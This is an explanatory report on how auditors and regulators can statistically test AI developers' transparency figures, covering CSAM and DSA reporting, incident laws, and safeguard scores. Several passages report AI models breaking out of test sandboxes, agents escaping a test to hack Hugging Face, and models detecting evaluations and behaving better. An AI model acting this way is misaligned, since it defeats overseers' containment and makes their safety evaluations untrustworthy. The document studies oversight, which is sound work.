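US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links to a table of the number of reports from each company. An auditor can add a developer's two half-yearly figures and compare the sum with NCMEC's yearly number. This would work for OpenAI, which publishes a count of reports, but not for Anthropic, whose 2025 figures are for pieces of content.

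The comparison would show whether a company published a different number from the one it filed, but not whether it failed to look for abuse material, because a company has to report such material only once it knows about it.

A company can file many reports that are of little use to the police. In 2025, NCMEC received about 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and concerned possible abuse material in training data. These contained no usable information about offenders or victims. NCMEC also lists companies whose reports mostly had too little information to determine where the offence took place. Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Character Technologies were on the list for 2025, though NCMEC says Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved in early 2026.

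Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. A change in the number of AI-related reports may therefore reflect a change in how companies fill in the form.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of the Claude.ai service that fall under the Act, so its period and scope both differ from those of the worldwide totals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains OpenAI's counting rules, some of which would mislead an analyst who overlooked them. For example, OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, so its suspensions are not comparable with Anthropic's bans.

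OpenAI also calculates a category's median response time as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose a category has two subcategories with ten notices each, all answered in one hour, and a third with 1,000 notices, all answered in 100 hours. The category's reported median would be one hour, although 98% of the notices took 100 hours. OpenAI discloses the rule, but a company could use it to hide slow responses by dividing its quick cases into more subcategories.

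*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) shows how to check such reports against individual records. Online platforms must send the EU a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, which is held in a public database. The researchers collected all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared the number of actions in the database with the totals in the platforms' own reports.

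For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, the counts in the platforms' reports and the database differed by about 7% for Facebook and about 5% for Instagram. YouTube's report listed 29.95 million of these actions (excluding advertisements), while the database listed 0.17 million. For actions that followed notices of illegal content, Snapchat's report listed 2,961 and the database listed 1,755,538.

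Mismatches this large, and in both directions, look more like the result of incompatible counting methods than an attempt to improve a figure. Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms used different procedures for the two systems. An auditor who finds a similar mismatch at an AI developer should first ask how the developer produced each number. Facebook's and Instagram's figures show that close agreement is possible, so a large unexplained gap is harder to excuse.

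The Act also sets stricter rules for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and each company calculates its own number. Too few services are near this cutoff for a density test, but an auditor can check whether a reported number is plausible. For example, YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under these rules and gave it four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

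### What incident-reporting laws would let a regulator test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential reporting portal but gives no counts.

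New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require them to tell the public, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

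The definition of a reportable incident is the most important cutoff in these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's first summary could therefore omit this widely known incident even if every company obeyed the law.

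OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the state widens the definition, the number of reports should rise even if AI systems become no more dangerous. Cal OES could prepare by keeping a list of cases that narrowly miss the current definition and applying both definitions to them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) include how to handle incident information among the choices California has to make early, and say the state must ensure it receives enough of that information.

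The yearly totals will probably be too small for outsiders to test. Suppose ten reportable incidents occur in an average year. Chance alone would produce a total of seven or fewer about 22% of the time, and only a total of four or fewer would be significantly low at the 5% level. If developers hid half of their incidents, the total would fall that low in about 44% of years. This calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the true average, which nobody does yet.

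Cal OES could learn more from the individual reports. SB 53's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but the law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. Unless Cal OES also asks for the discovery date, it cannot tell from the form whether a report was on time. It can still measure the time from the incident to its receipt of the report, but the company could misstate the incident date, and an incident in which an AI agent misbehaves for weeks has no single date.

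The European code's deadlines give companies an incentive to relabel incidents. A company that is eight days into a cybersecurity breach has missed the five-day deadline, but would be on time if it called the incident another kind of serious harm. The authorities could calculate the share of reports labelled as cybersecurity breaches at each length of delay and look for a sudden drop after day five. California's 24-hour rule creates a similar incentive to decide that a risk was not imminent. With a few dozen reports a year, regulators would need several years of data for such a test, so reading the original descriptions and reclassifying the incidents would be quicker.

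They could also compare one company's reports to different governments. If California, New York and the EU all receive a report of the same incident, the dates and description should agree. A discovery date of 3 March in one report and 10 March in another would need an explanation, and spotting the mismatch takes no statistics. SB 53 allows California to share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but requires it to consider trade secrets and security first. The law also lets Cal OES receive incident reports from the public, which gives the state a second source that developers do not control.

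### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect AI incidents from public sources, and an auditor could search these collections for incidents that a company failed to report. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards. The rest came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors select the incidents.

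These databases contain little information from the companies themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the incidents with companies' filings to the SEC, the US financial regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The databases are therefore fairly independent of the companies, but they rely on the press. When newspapers take more interest in AI, the number of recorded incidents can rise without any change in safety. A failure inside a company that no journalist hears about will not appear, even if SB 53 requires the company to report it.

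An auditor should therefore start with the incidents in the databases and check which of them the company reported, as the Liverpool researchers did with injured workers. Suppose 15 publicly known incidents met the law's definition and the company reported six of them to the regulator. The reporting rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. The 40% figure is also probably too high for all incidents, because a company has little to gain by hiding something already in the news.

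The databases are less useful for testing deadlines. Allmendinger and colleagues had company filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They could date only 1,036 of these incidents from when the harm began, and had to use the date given in the database for the other 865.

Attributing incidents to companies is uncertain too. The researchers used two AI models to identify who had provided and who had deployed each system. The models' agreement about the deployer ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A few wrongly attributed incidents could make a company that reported every incident appear to have omitted some.

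Comparing countries will also be difficult for some time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The data fields that the tests need

A regulator could make most of the earlier tests possible by requiring developers to report the following fields. Developers probably already have much of this information in their moderation systems and incident logs.

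| Field | What a regulator could check with it |
|---|---|
| Times of the event, the first internal warning, the confirmation and the receipt of the report | Whether the company chose a late discovery date, and whether reports pile up at a deadline |
| Every version of each record, with the author and time of each change | Whether staff changed a date or category after noticing that a case would count against the company |
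| Severity at first entry | Whether serious cases become minor ones before they reach the regulator |
| Cases that the company decided not to report, with the reason | Whether there are too many cases just outside the reporting cutoff |
| Exact monthly counts | Whether the figures vary too little, and whether parts add up to totals |
| Definitions, with the dates on which they applied | Whether a jump coincides with a change in what the company counts |
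| Detection method for each case | Whether a new classifier or filter explains a rise |
| Number of active accounts, or another measure of use | Whether the rate changed or only the amount of activity |

The cases that a company decided not to report are the hardest to obtain, but they are among the most useful because without them the regulator sees only one side of the reporting cutoff. The regulator does not have to collect them all. Developers could record cases that fall just short of the cutoff and let inspectors check the records, as British employers do with over-three-day injuries.

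A dispersion test needs about 30 periods of data to detect smoothing that removes half of the variance. Collecting them would take 15 years with half-yearly counts but two and a half years with monthly ones. An analyst would also have to allow for growth, since counts that double or increase eightfold in six months will hide a lot of smoothing.

Dated definitions are easy to provide, and the four surviving editions of Anthropic's page already partly serve this purpose because readers can see when the wording changed. When a company changes a definition or a unit, it should also publish one period's figures under both the old and new versions. If Anthropic had given the number of pieces of content as well as the number of reports for early 2026, readers would know whether its child-safety count had tripled or risen tenfold.

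## Testing AI developers' safeguard scores

A safeguard score is how often an AI model or its filters resist misuse or avoid unsafe behaviour in a test. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A developer can run the same test many times and publish the result it prefers, whereas a hospital gets only one infection count each month.

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be useless. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. In one kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides malicious instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. For models tested as agents, developers report how often the models take unsafe actions, such as opening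 files they have no permission to use.

Scores are comparable only if the same safeguards were running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests run without the additional safeguards that the company uses in production. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An attack success rate measured on one may therefore be wrong for the other.

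### Small differences between models

Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

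The GRIM test checks whether a whole number of cases can produce a reported percentage, and it can also be used to find the smallest number of cases that could. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 faced the same number of scenarios, and each scenario counted once, they faced at least 359. With exactly 359, Mythos 5.2 would have broken the rules in 11 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 12. If the numbers of scenarios differed, they could be as low as 32 and 30 respectively, with one failure each. The calculation does not apply if Anthropic averaged repeated attempts or gave some scenarios more weight.

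The next table shows how much the number of scenarios matters, assuming that they are independent.

| Scenarios per model | 95% confidence interval around 3.1% | Gap between 3.1% and 3.3%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 359 | 1.7% to 5.4% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% to 4.4% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.8% to 3.5% | 0.8 |
| 120,000 | 3.0% to 3.2% | 2.8 |

A test would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points. The gap between 3.1% and 39% is about 13 standard errors, even with 359 scenarios. The scores are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, but probably cannot show whether it is safer than Opus 5.5.

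An analyst who has the result of each scenario could compare two models better by looking only at the scenarios in which one misbehaved and the other did not. She could also check for near-duplicates, because a test made up of 50 slight variations on each of 20 situations may contain little more information than 20 independent scenarios.

Some results are reported with sample sizes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a trial in which people worked on biology and chemistry tasks with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 runs from 54% to 96%, so the two scenarios may not differ.

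Readers need the denominator for very low rates too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. In ten million responses, that could mean almost 1,000 cases. The rate also depends on how many of the actions the monitor can recognise.

### Scatter between repeated runs

If a developer publishes several runs of the same test, an analyst can check whether the results vary as much as chance alone would produce. If the true attack success rate is 4% and each run consists of 500 independent attempts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.04 × 0.96/500), or about 0.9 percentage points.

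Suppose five runs produce 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 successful attacks. The dispersion index is 2/19.2, or about 0.1, with 4 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce results this even only about once in 750 times.

This would be suspicious if each run used a new random sample of attacks, but safety tests often reuse the same prompts. A few prompts may defeat a filter almost every time while the rest almost never do. In the extreme case, the same 20 of the 500 prompts always succeed, and every honest run gives exactly 4%. If prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of success, the variance between honest runs is:

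Variance of the count = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If 500 prompts each have a 4% chance of working, a run averages 20 successes, with a variance of 19.2. If 40 of those prompts work half the time and the other 460 never work, the average is still 20, but the variance is 10. An analyst therefore needs the results for each prompt before she can say that a series of runs varies too little.

Scores can also vary too much between runs. Developers often use another AI model to judge whether a response was harmful, and changing the judge or its instructions can shift every score in a run. The usual confidence interval is then too narrow, because it covers only chance differences between attempts.

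### Publishing the best run

A developer can improve a score without improving the model by repeating a noisy test and publishing the best result. If it makes k independent runs, the expected lowest attack success rate is approximately:

Expected best = true rate − dₖ × standard deviation

Here dₖ is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The next table shows the result for a filter that really lets through 4% of attacks, when each run uses a fresh sample.

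| Number of runs | Expected best, 500 attempts per run | Expected best, 5,000 attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 3.5% |

With ten runs of 500 attempts, the developer could report that a 4% rate had fallen by about a third even though nothing had changed. Each published figure would be a true measurement and would pass the GRIM test. Larger tests reduce the effect of chance. Reusing the same prompts often does too, because results then vary less between runs.

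A fresh test can check a reported score because luck in the first test should not carry over. But one retest is weak evidence. If the developer reports 2.7% and an outside laboratory finds 4%, each from 500 attempts, the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the laboratory made 20 independent comparisons of this kind and found the same average difference, that average would be more than four standard errors from zero.

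Choosing the best of several versions of a model is different from choosing the best of several runs, because the versions may really differ in safety. Releasing the safest version is sensible, but the developer should then measure it again on new prompts, because part of its lead was probably luck.

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models' capabilities by asking users to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that its operators let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level, or about 16 points if the standard error were eight points.

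The operators replied that they invited every company to submit more models, and that it was not unfair to one company if another chose to run more tests. This is a better response to the complaint about access than to the one about selection, because companies that submit more models still gain an advantage even when all are free to do so. Votes cast after a model's release reduce that advantage, since they don't depend on the luck that helped the version get chosen.

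No comparable study of safety scores appears to exist. Outsiders can collect evidence from a public ranking, but most safety tests happen inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how common gaming is.

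Developers publish some unfavourable scores. Anthropic reported that in certain agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. In September 2026 Anthropic also described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. These disclosures show that Anthropic does not hide every bad result, but a company that publishes some bad scores could still report only the best run of a particular test.

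### Tests that disappear or change

System cards can also look better if a developer drops the tests on which its models do badly. An auditor can compare two successive cards and mark each test in the first as kept, dropped, replaced or redefined. She should mark them before seeing the new scores, so that the scores cannot influence her.

Suppose the first card has 40 tests, and the 12 with the worst results count as weak spots. The next card omits 12 tests, eight of which were weak spots. If the developer had dropped 12 tests at random, eight or more would be weak spots only about once in 500 times. The developer could still have a good reason, since a test may give bad results because its questions are faulty. Developers also drop tests on which every model scores nearly 100%, but that should remove the best results, not the worst.

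This comparison cannot detect tests that the developer ran but never published. For example, Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on all the cybersecurity evaluations "we report in this system card". The wording is accurate and does not imply worse results elsewhere, but an auditor would ask for a list of all the evaluations Anthropic ran.

As with a changed definition of an incident, a developer that makes a test harder should run both the old and new versions on at least one model.

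Dated corrections also help. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a list of corrections two days later. One changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". Vending-Bench measures capability, not safety, but the correction shows why a card should give the results for every setting. Picking the best of several effort levels gives the same kind of advantage as picking the best of several runs.

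### When a model recognises the test

A score can also be too good because the model notices it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. This can happen without the developer doing anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read some of the model's internal states and had a second AI model rate each transcript from its behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

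This effect could be large enough to reverse the order of the two models' sandbox scores. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in the same 43% of sandbox scenarios and Opus 5.5 in the same 36%, and that neither broke out when it did. In the scenarios where it didn't suspect a test, Mythos 5.2's breakout rate would be 3.1%/0.57, or 5.4%, and Opus 5.5's would be 3.3%/0.64, or 5.2%. Mythos 5.2 would then have the higher rate in those scenarios, despite its lower published rate.

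None of the statistical tests for gaming can detect this, because the counts are correct and vary normally. To detect it, a developer would have to run versions of the same scenarios that differ in how much they look like tests, and compare the results.

### Staying under a developer's own threshold

Developers also set their own risk thresholds, which trigger extra precautions when a model crosses them. A developer might be tempted to keep a result just below a threshold. In principle, this would produce bunching there, but the data are almost never sufficient to test for it.

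The Colombian purchasing study had tens of thousands of records near a single limit, whereas an AI developer releases only a few major models a year and has a handful of thresholds. Some of those thresholds have no fixed number, so a model's distance from them cannot be plotted. For example, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the second threshold for biological risk, but notes that it is unclear what score would have crossed it.

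The developer can also change the threshold that results are judged against. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold may be reasonable when the developer understands the risk better. An auditor can compare the date of the change with the dates of the test results, and check whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

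Pooling results from several developers would provide more data. The auditor could express each result as a percentage of its threshold and count how many fall just below and just above 100%. If honest results near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, and gaming put 80% of nearby results below it, she would need about 20 nearby results for an 80% chance of detecting the pattern.

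Even 20 results might mislead her. A developer may delay releasing a model that crosses a threshold until it has better safeguards, which would leave fewer published results above the threshold without any manipulation. Successive models from one company are related, so their results are not independent. And 95% of one developer's threshold may represent a different danger from 95% of another's. Pooling is useful for collecting cases to investigate, but it would not be a reliable test of gaming.

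### What outside evaluators have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared several of Anthropic's statements with the evidence behind them. The statements are more about danger from the models' capabilities and behaviour than about individual safeguard scores, but the comparisons show what an outsider with access can find.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". GRIM could not have caught this error, because the number of "no" answers was still a whole number. A single error is not evidence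 that Anthropic tends to err in one direction.

The August report raised a harder question because its result was close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

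METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

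METR's estimate for October is too imprecise to distinguish a true value of 1.97 from one of 2.03. METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

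Whether the threshold was crossed also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In September Anthropic reported that its measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration "attributable" to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the part due to AI would be a factor of about 1.7. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate of the overall pace and still conclude that the threshold had not been crossed.

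The August public statement understated how close Anthropic might be to the threshold, because it left out uncertainty that the private version contained. Omitting that uncertainty is different from gaming the estimate. Evidence of gaming would be, for example, staff replacing an earlier calculation above two with a lower one because the first would have triggered the threshold. METR's published findings include nothing like that. A single result just below a threshold is also not evidence of bunching.

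Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. Mowshowitz disagrees with the decision about Mythos 5.2.

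Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could say where the important redactions were, but not what they covered.

Contracts can also create selective disclosure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews, readers need to know how many it commissioned, because it could have published only the favourable ones, much like reporting only the best runs of a test.

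### What to publish with each score

The easiest improvement is for developers to publish the number of trials and failures beside every percentage. "11 of 359 scenarios" takes up hardly more space than "3.1%", and it lets readers calculate a confidence interval and run GRIM. If a test repeats scenarios, the developer should also report how many different scenarios it used and the number of attempts at each.

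A developer should report every completed run, including those on earlier versions of the model, and explain why it abandoned any others. Readers could then easily see, for example, that a figure of 2.7% was the best of ten runs averaging 4%. Results for each prompt would let an auditor check the scatter properly. Publishing the prompts could help attackers or let developers train models to pass, so the public file could identify each prompt by a code number while an auditor sees the text.

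Before the test, the developer should write and date a protocol that specifies the model version, the active safeguards, the effort level, the number of runs, the judging method and any threshold. If the developer deposits a copy with an independent body, nobody can later change the protocol to suit the result. The developer should list any later changes with their dates.

A developer could still run the test privately before writing the protocol. To rule that out, an auditor would need access to the company's computing records and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and say that current practice reaches the first at best. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only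 at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.
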